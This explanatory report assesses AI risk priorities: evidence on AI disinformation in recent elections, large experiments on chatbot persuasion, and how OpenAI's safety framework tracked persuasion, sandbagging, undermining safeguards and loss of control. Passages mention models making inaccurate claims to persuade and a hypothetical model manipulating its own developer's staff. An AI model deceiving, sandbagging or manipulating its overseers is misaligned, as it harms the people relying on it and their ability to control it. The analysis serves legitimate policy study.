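| AI research automation and autonomy | Not applicable, because the developer is the user | Computing power, mainly for large training runs | Monitoring doesn't | The developer, while others share the benefit | Poorly outside staged tests |
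| Social influence | Rarely | No | Mostly not | AI developers and online platforms, sometimes in lost revenue | Poorly, because harms are gradual and hard to trace |

Biology comes out ahead on almost every question, but that is not a reason for funders to favor it and give up on the other three risks. Tractability is how much difference additional effort would make, which the present strength of safeguards doesn't measure. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well its safeguards resisted attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). It attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort and money developers invest. Biology is therefore ahead partly because it was already a priority, and the ten-minute figure for other harmful requests may be a sign of neglect.

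More spending won't remove every difference between risks. Defenders and attackers ask similar questions about software flaws, so a dollar spent on classifiers will probably achieve less in cyber than in biology, but a dollar spent on patching might do well. Before giving a whole risk a low score for tractability, an analyst should check that the score doesn't reflect only one kind of safeguard.

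A risk that is hard to reduce can deserve more money than an easier one if it is large enough. A project that removes 5% of a risk with an expected harm of 100 units prevents 5 units of harm, while a project of equal cost that removes 40% of a 10-unit risk prevents only 4. Difficulty justifies a lower priority only when the difference in tractability outweighs the differences in size and neglectedness.

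A funder can reasonably give less to a problem that money won't solve. But a company that can't make a dangerous capability safe still has to decide whether to build and release it, and the lack of an adequate safeguard is a stronger reason to delay the release, keep the weights private or stop the training run.

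## What did AI disinformation do in the 2024 elections, and how persuasive is AI?

At the start of 2024, disinformation was near the top of many lists of AI risks. In January, the World Economic Forum's annual survey of experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk. The Forum warned that AI was amplifying distorted information that "could destabilize societies". More than two billion people voted that year, and almost anyone could fake a politician's voice or face. The expected disaster didn't happen, which became a large part of the case for ranking persuasion lower.

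Similar alarms had been raised before and had faded. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists several. In 2019 OpenAI held back the most capable versions of GPT-2, partly because of their potential to generate misinformation. When Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023, news outlets reported fears of a deluge of misinformation. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted at the time that no deluge would follow, because AI reduces the cost of producing false content but not the cost of distributing it. The 2024 elections were a fair test of both forecasts.

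### What researchers counted in 2024

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied the elections as they happened. According to TechInformed, CETaS found AI interference in only 19 of the 112 national elections held between January 2023 and its report in May 2024. It then followed that summer's UK, French and European Parliament elections. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports that CETaS confirmed just 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK, and concluded that AI had not meaningfully affected the results. It reached a similar conclusion about the US presidential election in November.

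A count of viral cases misses fakes that spread through private messages or that nobody recognised as AI-made. Measuring the effect of fakes on an election result is also very hard. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a campaign that moved 1% of voters could easily escape notice. Cutting the margin to 0.3 points would take more than 100,000 respondents, and the poll still couldn't show how people would have voted without the fakes. Sam Stockwell, who led the research, said the lack of evidence was reassuring but that "there can be no complacency" (National Technology News, *Alan Turing Institute urges action after widespread election disinformation campaigns*). *Lessons Learned* (Stockwell, 2025) proposes requiring social media platforms to give access to data on disinformation campaigns.

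Kapoor and Narayanan instead examined each of the 78 uses of AI in a database of 2024 elections compiled by the magazine *WIRED*, and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. A California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to talk to voters. Journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government retribution. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, the researchers estimated that making something similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

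The small total is ambiguous because the database may be missing many entries, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. A list by the German Marshall Fund, which began a few months earlier, has 133 cases. Both lists count cases, not viewers, so a fake that reached ten million people counts the same as one that reached a hundred.

Meta said in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during that year's major elections. That figure leaves out AI content that the fact-checkers did not examine or could not identify. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since the start of the year, some of which involved hacking. It said it had seen no evidence that its models helped them build viral audiences, but it could not see operations that used another company's model or an open-weight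 one.

These counts have different weaknesses, which makes their agreement more convincing. They are good evidence that AI fakes did not flood the 2024 elections. They are much poorer evidence about AI-written text, because a comment or news article written by a language model carries no visible sign of its origin, so all of the counts could miss it.

### Romania's annulled vote

Romania is the case people most often raise against this conclusion. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who trailed far behind in most polls, won the first round of the presidential election. The government then declassified intelligence documents describing a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu, and on 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the vote. The court cited undeclared campaign funding and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence.

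The court mentioned AI, but the published documents dealt mainly with networks of accounts and paid influencers, which need no generative AI. The origin of the campaign is also in dispute. Romanian journalists later reported that a mainstream party had paid for some of the TikTok activity that ended up helping Georgescu. Nobody has shown how many votes the campaign changed, or how many of those changes depended on AI. Romania is therefore weak evidence about how persuasive AI is, but better evidence about how severe the harm can be, because the suspicion of manipulation was enough to get an election result annulled.

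### Why the effect was small

Kapoor and Narayanan focus mainly on demand. They argue that people look for information that fits what they already believe, so false stories mostly reach those who agree with them, and additional stories compete for the same readers. The Alan Turing Institute likewise told the UK Parliament in written evidence that people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with the message. It added that AI produced little misleading content compared with the false statements of politicians and influencers. Carr and Köhler (2024), in *AI-pocalypse Now?*, add that the best-known fakes in the United States and Taiwan were quickly exposed.

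Entrenched voters may be hard to convert, but a fake can still make them angrier or more likely to vote. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* quotes the researcher Schiff, who thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring "partisan animus" and cementing misleading impressions of candidates. A study that measures only whether people switched sides will miss these effects. Kapoor and Narayanan say their account of demand may fit best in polarised countries where the main parties are equally good at reaching voters. A new democracy with weak parties could be more vulnerable.

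Older methods of spreading disinformation were already cheap, too. "Cheap fakes" are misleading edits made with ordinary tools, such as a video of the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi with the word "not" cut out. The News Literacy Project, which documented misinformation about the 2024 US election, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content. PolitiFact singles out two false stories from the final weeks of the campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, and neither depended on AI.

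The money AI saves on making fakes becomes important only when someone wants thousands of different versions and has a way to deliver them. In January 2024, a New Orleans street magician spent 20 minutes and $1 making a fake recording of Joe Biden's voice that told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. If a voice actor would have charged $300, the saving would matter little to a well-funded campaign. But 10,000 recordings, each mentioning the listener's own town, would cost $3 million with the actor and $10,000 with the magician's method.

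*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a rival explanation. It reports that influencers, political consultants and others often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote a candidate rather than attack one, because deception risks legal penalties and damage to their reputations. The consultant behind the Biden call, for instance, was fined $6 million and faced 13 felony charges. Better tools should change little if low demand kept the effect small, but if fear of punishment did, the restraint could disappear as soon as campaigns see their rivals get away with deception.

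### How persuasive is AI in conversation?

Most of the 2024 evidence concerns images, recordings and posts that people saw in passing. A chatbot can also answer objections, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on that ability. A team that included the UK AI Security Institute and several universities had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues.

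Participants rated their agreement with a political position, talked with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated their agreement again. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight persuasion strategies. They measured the persuasive effect as the difference in average opinion, on a 100-point scale, between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The typical conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

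The average effect was 9.4 percentage points, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. In one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month.

The table shows how much each change added to a model's effect.

| What changed | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of its written message | 3.6 |
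| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025) instead of the older one (August 2024) | 3.5 |
| A reward model choosing the replies of two open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 |

Post-training and prompting made the biggest differences between models. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about six points to nine, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Across the experiments, post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The best prompt, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, increased it by 27%,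 from 8.3 points to 10.6.

Model size mattered less, so forecasts based on computing power would show persuasion improving slowly. But of two GPT-4o versions released less than eight months apart, and probably the same size, the newer was 3.5 points more persuasive. An evaluator who tested only when a company released a larger model would have missed that increase.

Personalisation never added more than one point, even when the model knew a participant's age, politics and reasons for holding a view. This gives little support to the fear that AI would persuade people by tailoring its arguments to their weaknesses. Models persuaded more when they made more checkable claims, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions.

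Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84). It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. In those combinations, the chatbot made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

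The false claims were probably a by-product of making the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Training the models to imitate successful conversations improved accuracy by almost five points without reducing persuasion. These results give less reason to hope that training models to be accurate would also make them much less persuasive.

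Opinions about a policy are easier to move than votes, so experiments with real candidates are a useful check. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the leading candidates before the 2024 US election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects in Canada and Poland were closer to ten points. The US effect may have been smaller because American voters already knew both candidates very well. These effects were still larger than those researchers usually find for political advertisements.

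### From a paid study to an election

AI can have a ten-point effect in an experiment without visibly affecting an election. Participants in the experiments were paid and had the conversation in front of them. Most kept talking after the two turns required for payment, which suggests that they found the conversation interesting. But outside an experiment, people have to start a political conversation with a chatbot themselves and keep it going despite distractions. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck.

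The effect on overall opinion depends on how many voters have these conversations with chatbots. If 1% of voters have one with the study's average effect of 9.4 points, average opinion across all voters moves by about 0.09 points, or about 0.04 a month later if 40% of the effect lasts. If 20% of voters have one, average opinion moves by about 1.9 points, or 0.75 a month later. The larger shift could matter in a close race, though a shift on an opinion scale is not the same as a shift in votes, and chatbots arguing for opposite sides would partly cancel each other out.

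AI can reach far more people now than in 2024. OpenAI reported 200 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation found that one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot. According to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), about twice as many had already received election information from an AI search summary. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source, but people can be influenced by sources they don't especially trust.

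These users are mostly asking for information, and an ordinary chatbot has no instructions to persuade them. The experimental effects would appear in an election only if somebody slanted the answers. The company that runs the chatbot could do this directly. Outsiders can try to do it through the material the chatbot draws on, and CETaS's review of elections in 2025 describes such data-poisoning attacks. Legitimate campaigns also want to influence the answers. Xinhua reports that the progressive group Run for Something has launched a platform that tracks how language models describe candidates and recommends ways to change those descriptions.

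### The elections of 2025 and 2026

CETaS also found that people had used AI in the 2025 elections for financial scams, for attempts to reduce turnout, and for disinformation that was harder to debunk. Kapoor and Narayanan had set scams aside as a different problem. That was reasonable for a study of political misinformation, but a ranking of persuasion risk should count scams somewhere, because victims of a fake politician's investment scheme lose money.

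The largest change came in American political advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks campaign advertising, found 33 AI-generated or AI-enhanced ads in its first count in May 2026. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) puts the total at 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them. By mid-October there were 220 ads and spending had reached at least $137 million (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). The final figure was $187 million, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

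Some of the ads showed things that never happened. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at a card that read "Death to America". More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclaimer, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

The spending figures mostly measure what campaigns paid to show the ads, because making them is cheap. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about distribution therefore applies to an anonymous troll with no audience, but not to a campaign with $10 million for television time. The figures also don't measure the ads' effect on votes. Without AI, the same groups would probably have bought the same airtime for ordinary attack ads, so the effect of AI is only the difference between the effects of the two kinds of ad. The growth rate is uncertain as well. The researchers find ads through news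 reports, disclaimers and visible signs of AI, and Michael Franz, co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, says in its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that they miss less obvious uses. They are most likely to find blatant fakes, so their data is a poor test of whether campaigns still avoid subtle deception.

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, says the operatives tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and some legitimate outlets published them. Convincing text got the stories accepted, and the outlets then distributed them. This is more worrying than the results OpenAI described in 2024, although it isn't clear how many people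 read the stories or believed them.

Ahmed also describes 2026 tests of popular chatbots by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. Voters who ask a chatbot whether a video is real may get a confident wrong answer. Before the midterms, experts told Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, that voters might start to doubt real material as well. A politician can exploit that doubt by dismissing a genuine recording as fake, and counting fakes would not measure that harm.

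### Did a quiet 2024 justify a lower priority?

It did for some claims about AI and not for others. Suppose an analyst in 2023 gave a 50% chance to the idea that cheap AI fakes could swing major elections, and thought that, if so, there was a 60% chance of clear evidence by the end of 2024. If the idea was wrong, there would be no such evidence. After a year without it, the analyst should lower the estimate to about 29%:

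(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.29

Now suppose the same analyst thought there was a 50% chance that persuasive chatbots could swing elections once a large share of voters talked politics with them. Few voters did in 2024, so even if the idea was right, there was perhaps a 5% chance of seeing chatbots swing an election that year. By the same calculation, seeing no such effect lowers the estimate only to 49%.

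These numbers are invented to illustrate a real difference. The forecast that AI fakes would overwhelm the 2024 elections was wrong, and Kapoor and Narayanan's was much closer. Funders and governments had good reason to stop treating a flood of deepfakes as the most urgent AI risk, particularly while AI's hacking ability was improving so quickly. They had much less reason to stop measuring how well AI persuades people in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues were still collecting their data when OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked capabilities in April 2025.

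Persuasion is also likely to be harder to notice than hacking. People usually notice a stolen database or a locked network, but they can mistake a two-point shift in opinion for ordinary politics. Continued testing is worth the effort, given the harm that missing such a shift could do. The most useful missing data are how many people discuss politics with chatbots, for how long, and whether their views change afterwards. AI companies could supply the first two from their own records.

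## How did AI companies change the list of capabilities they track?

OpenAI (2023) published its first safety framework, a "beta" version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It covered only four kinds of capability: persuasion, cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. The company wanted the smallest set of "tripwires" that would catch any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It wanted an increase in any one category to trigger a response, because capabilities in different areas may improve at different rates.

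### The four categories of 2023

OpenAI gave each category four levels of risk: low, medium, high and critical. If a model's risk was still high after safeguards, the company would not release it, and if the risk was still critical, the company would stop developing it. OpenAI admitted that the boundaries between levels were speculative. These were the levels for persuasion:

| Level | How persuasive the model is | What OpenAI expected to follow |
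|---|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article | Negligible impact |
| Medium | As persuasive as typical human writing or conversation, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source | Significant help for biased journalism, scams and campaigns to get out the vote |
| High | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Possibly dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling states and interfering with democracy |

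The main worry was that a model could produce, at almost no cost, persuasive material as strong as its abilities allowed. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of work.

By early 2025 OpenAI had already rated recent models "medium" on persuasion. The next level, "high", was much harder to reach because it required a model to be about as persuasive as a country-wide change agent. Researchers can compare a chatbot with an op-ed in an experiment, but it is much less clear how they would compare one with a person whose work affects a whole country and has no control group. A model could therefore become considerably more persuasive and still be rated medium, which made the high level a poor warning.

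The 2023 categories were also broader than their names. Persuasion included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information). Model autonomy included a model's ability to do AI research and to copy itself.

### What changed in April 2025

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced two lists of capabilities, "tracked categories" and "research categories". OpenAI has mature tests and continuing safeguards for the tracked categories, which are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (its term for AI research automation). The research categories could cause or contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. They are long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and adaptation, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), undermining safeguards, and nuclear and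 radiological weapons. Persuasion was on neither list.

Most of these changes came from splitting old categories. OpenAI separated AI research from other kinds of model autonomy because it poses a distinct risk and needs different tests. The company didn't track the other kinds because it thought its account of how they could cause harm was still too undeveloped. It moved nuclear weapons because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting.

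OpenAI also dropped the low and medium levels, saying they had played no practical part in its decisions. High now meant that a model could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and critical meant that it could create a new kind of threat. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the lower levels helped people think about how capable different models were. Both points are fair, since a medium rating did not stop a release, but outsiders could tell from a move from low to medium that something had changed.

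The thresholds also changed, so a critical rating in 2026 does not mean what it would have meant in 2023. In OpenAI's first version, a model qualified as critical for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". In 2025, OpenAI required this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is easier to meet. A model also qualified if it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal, and this second criterion stayed almost the same.

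The critical threshold for AI research became harder to reach. The 2023 example was a model that could find and confirm a way to double computing efficiency by itself. The 2025 version requires either a superhuman research agent or several months of sustained progress in which each generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

Another new rule allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release, announce the change, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions limit how companies could drive each other's standards down, but standards could still fall if the least careful company kept lowering its own and the others stayed only slightly more careful.

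*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the site AI Lab Watch, points out two gaps in the new version. OpenAI had not worked out what it would do about critical capabilities, a gap that became important sixteen months later. It also gave no details of its capability tests.

### Applying the five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. By tracking cyberattack and AI research automation, the company implied that both meet all five, but it did not go through them one by one for cyberattack. For persuasion, it gave only an overall verdict, that the risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". In the table, "stated" marks OpenAI's own verdicts. The others are judgements based on the available evidence.

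| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Cyberattack | AI research automation | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from frontier AI to severe harm | Yes | Yes (stated) | Yes, but indirect |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Severe | A plausible way for the capability to cause harm above OpenAI's severity bar | Yes | Yes (stated) | Doubtful |
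| Net new | An outcome that existing tools (those of 2021, for example) could not produce at that scale, at that cost or for that attacker | Yes | Yes (stated) | Yes, for small groups |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel immediately or have no feasible way to repair | Yes | Potentially (stated) | Mostly no |

**Plausible.** A cyberattack has a short path to severe harm, because a model that can break into well-protected systems could disable a power plant or a hospital. AI research automation has a longer path, in which faster research would produce new capabilities and risks that might then exceed the company's ability to oversee them. Persuasion also has a long path, which OpenAI described in 2023 as leading from cheap persuasion to changed election results. If a long path is acceptable for AI research, it is hard to reject persuasion on this criterion.

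Hacking ability is more **measurable** than the ability to do AI research. Evaluators can watch a model break into a test network, which is fairly close to the harm itself. For AI research, OpenAI's high threshold is a model as useful to each OpenAI researcher as a very good mid-career engineer would have been in 2024, and no benchmark measures that directly. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could give only a wide range for how much progress had sped up.

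Randomised experiments measure persuasion more cleanly, but a change of opinion during a paid study does not show that someone would vote differently. OpenAI also had less evidence in April 2025, before the largest experiments were finished.

OpenAI probably thought persuasion failed the **severe** criterion, since it mentioned its definition of severe harm in the same sentence as its verdict. That definition requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Romania's annulled election was a serious harm to democracy, but it would not come close to either threshold. Scams with an average loss of $2,000 would need 100 million victims to reach $200 billion. A manipulated election might lead to a war, but only after several more steps. Persuasion does badly on this criterion largely because OpenAI's definition doesn't count a stolen election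 as a harm in itself, so the result reflects OpenAI's choice of which harms to count as much as any finding about AI.

Old activities such as propaganda and hacking can still count as **net new** under OpenAI's wording, which depends on whether the same attacker could have achieved the same result at the same scale and cost. Suppose somebody wants nine-minute political conversations with 10 million voters. Human callers would need 1.5 million hours, or more than 9,000 people working full-time for a month, and would cost $30 million at $20 an hour. If a chatbot conversation costs five cents, the total is $500,000. A rich national campaign could already have paid for the callers, so the result is new mainly for small groups and for anyone who could not hire thousands of people without being noticed.

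**Instantaneous or irremediable.** A harm needs only one of these properties to meet this criterion. Victims of many cyberattacks can restore their files from backups, but the damage begins at once. Most changes of opinion are gradual and partly reversible. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, less than half of the effect remained after a month. Romania could also hold its election again. A candidate who wins through manipulation and then holds office for years is an exception, but in general this criterion counts against persuasion more than any other criterion does.

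OpenAI therefore had reasonable grounds for not tracking persuasion. Its case is weakest on why persuasion isn't a research category either. The same five criteria can't explain that, because the research categories are for capabilities that don't meet them.

### Was OpenAI right to handle persuasion elsewhere?

OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through other rules and teams. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. The company also restricts political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, investigates misuse such as influence operations, and continues to study how persuasive its models are and how they affect users' emotional well-being. It argues that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and cites its work on provenance marks and its support for provenance bills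 in Florida and California.

The argument about society is the least convincing because it applies equally to the risks OpenAI kept. OpenAI's own table of safeguards includes contributing to pandemic preparedness for biology and to better defensive tools against cyberattacks. The usefulness of vaccines is not a reason for a company to stop testing whether its models help people make pathogens.

Mowshowitz agrees that persuasion needs a response from society but finds OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive", and points to the critical level from 2023. A model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest would be dangerous even before release, because it could manipulate the company's own staff. Rules about political campaigning wouldn't protect against this. The objection is right about such a model, but the experimental evidence doesn't suggest that one is close.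 Moving average opinion by nine points on a 100-point scale is far short of that ability.

Mowshowitz also asked OpenAI's o3 model to evaluate the decision. Its response described the reasoning as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended bringing persuasion back as at least a research category. An AI model's opinion is weak evidence, but the recommendation is sensible. For research categories, OpenAI promises to develop its account of how harm could occur, work on better tests, and publish summaries where feasible. Persuasion needed all of this work, which would not have delayed a release.

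Parts of the old category survived. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy includes social engineering when an attack requires it, and its category for undermining safeguards includes deception. But the framework no longer covers the persuasion of ordinary people, whether by a political campaign or by the chatbot they talk to.

In OpenAI's favour, some political misuse is easier to catch by investigating accounts than by testing models. The company caught the Iranian operation with the invented journalists because it could see how the operatives used ChatGPT, and a persuasion score would not have helped. A framework also becomes less useful if companies fill it with risks they can't define.

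But investigations can't show whether the next model will be more persuasive than the last. Regular published tests could have revealed the jump in persuasiveness between the two GPT-4o versions when it happened. OpenAI was probably right to stop treating persuasion as a reason to block a release, at least until it had a better threshold, but it probably should have kept persuasion on its research list.

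### Other companies and the European list

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. The two companies were assessing very similar technology, so the difference suggests that the choice depends heavily on what a company considers severe and how well it expects to be able to test for the capability.

Companies also borrow from one another. OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework with informing its five criteria. OpenAI also compares its reports on capabilities and safeguards to a similar system in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out Anthropic's safety commitments. METR first proposed such policies. Two frameworks may agree because one company copied the other's reasoning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

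Regulators have added their own list. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU AI Act, names four systemic risks: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The first three overlap heavily with what OpenAI was already tracking or researching, and harmful manipulation is close to the category it had dropped. Companies can't remove a risk from the EU's list by changing their own criteria.

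### A partial return in May 2026

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its legal compliance document from May 2026, lists harmful manipulation. OpenAI defines it as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. These examples are all political, so the definition does not fit a chatbot that harms one user at a time well.

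The table shows how OpenAI's treatment of each capability changed.

| Capability | December 2023 | April 2025 | May 2026 (legal framework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, as part of CBRN | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked, as part of CBRN | Research category | Part of CBRN, with more research planned |
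| AI research automation | Tracked, as part of model autonomy | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
| Other autonomy, including self-replication | Tracked, as part of model autonomy | Research categories | Part of loss of control, with exploratory tiers |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework | Listed as harmful manipulation, with no tiers |

A tier describes what a model can do at a given level of risk. For cyberattacks, the lowest tier includes help equivalent to public resources, and the highest is almost identical to the critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework. Before releasing a model, OpenAI checks which tier the model has reached and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI has published no tiers for manipulation, so an outsider can't tell how manipulative a model would have to be before OpenAI withheld it.

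OpenAI says its approach is still "exploratory" because this is a new area of systemic risk. That explanation is only partly convincing, because the company wrote three loss-of-control tiers, with examples, even though it calls most of them exploratory too. It had also written four levels for persuasion in 2023. Those levels were crude, but OpenAI could have replaced them with testable ones. For instance, a middle tier might begin when a model changes more minds than trained human canvassers do in the same randomised experiment, with the effect measured again a month later.

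OpenAI prefers to monitor manipulation after release, but that doesn't justify leaving out tiers either, because a company can do both, as OpenAI does for cyberattacks.

Being on a legal list still has some value. OpenAI has committed to assessing the whole framework at least once every 12 months, and it must consider changes in law and technology. The missing tiers will therefore come up for review, which would not have happened under the Preparedness Framework alone. For now, though, the return to the list has little practical effect.

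### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI announced another revision of the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face during testing. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI is rewriting it because its models are approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, and the company stressed that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the incident. In its own statement, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, a milder word than "rewrite".

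The revision was late by OpenAI's own standard. In April 2025, the company wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached a critical level, and that it would halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September 2026, while the 2025 version was still in force, OpenAI rated Astra critical for cybersecurity, its first model to receive that rating. By then the company had paused some of its work and was introducing stricter security, but it had set out these measures in separate announcements, so no single document contained the rules for a critical model.

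OpenAI mainly plans to change when safeguards apply. The 2025 version focuses on safeguards at release, except for critical models. OpenAI now wants to combine monitoring, alignment and containment during both training and deployment. This makes sense if a model can do damage during testing, since safeguards that start at release would come too late. OpenAI did not mention persuasion in its August statement, so there is no sign that the category will return to the company's own list.

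OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, gives a better idea of the direction. The company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was working on a framework to codify these practices but did not say whether this was the new Preparedness Framework or another document.

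It is also unclear who at OpenAI is responsible for tracking these capabilities. In 2023, the company made its Preparedness team responsible for research, evaluations, monitoring and forecasting under the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

OpenAI seems not to have published a new version of the framework by early December. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still uses the three tracked categories from April 2025. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra critical for cybersecurity and high for both biology and AI self-improvement. The model has no persuasion rating because persuasion is not a tracked category.

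## Why did government AI safety institutes turn to national security?

Governments began narrowing their lists of AI risks before OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025. That February, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the United States took "safety" out of its own institute's name. Both institutes kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks and weapons, so the changes mainly affected work on social harms.

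### Britain's two remits

The British institute started with a broad remit. In November 2023, the UK government announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the institute would explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for early tests. The first was dual-use capabilities, which covered cybercrime and weapons but also persuasion and large-scale disinformation. Another was societal impacts, which also included persuasion, along with discrimination, privacy, psychological effects and trust in democracy. The other two were the strength of safeguards and loss of control.

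Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, in a letter that the name was meant to reflect a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He cited a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the capabilities most relevant to national security, and said the change matched what the public would expect of such an institute.

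A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, one of the team's subjects would be the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Bias would stay with other parts of Kyle's department, which ran the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a funding competition, and a programme on AI assurance (checking that organisations use AI responsibly). The letter doesn't mention misinformation, so it is unclear whether "freedom of speech" was meant to include it.

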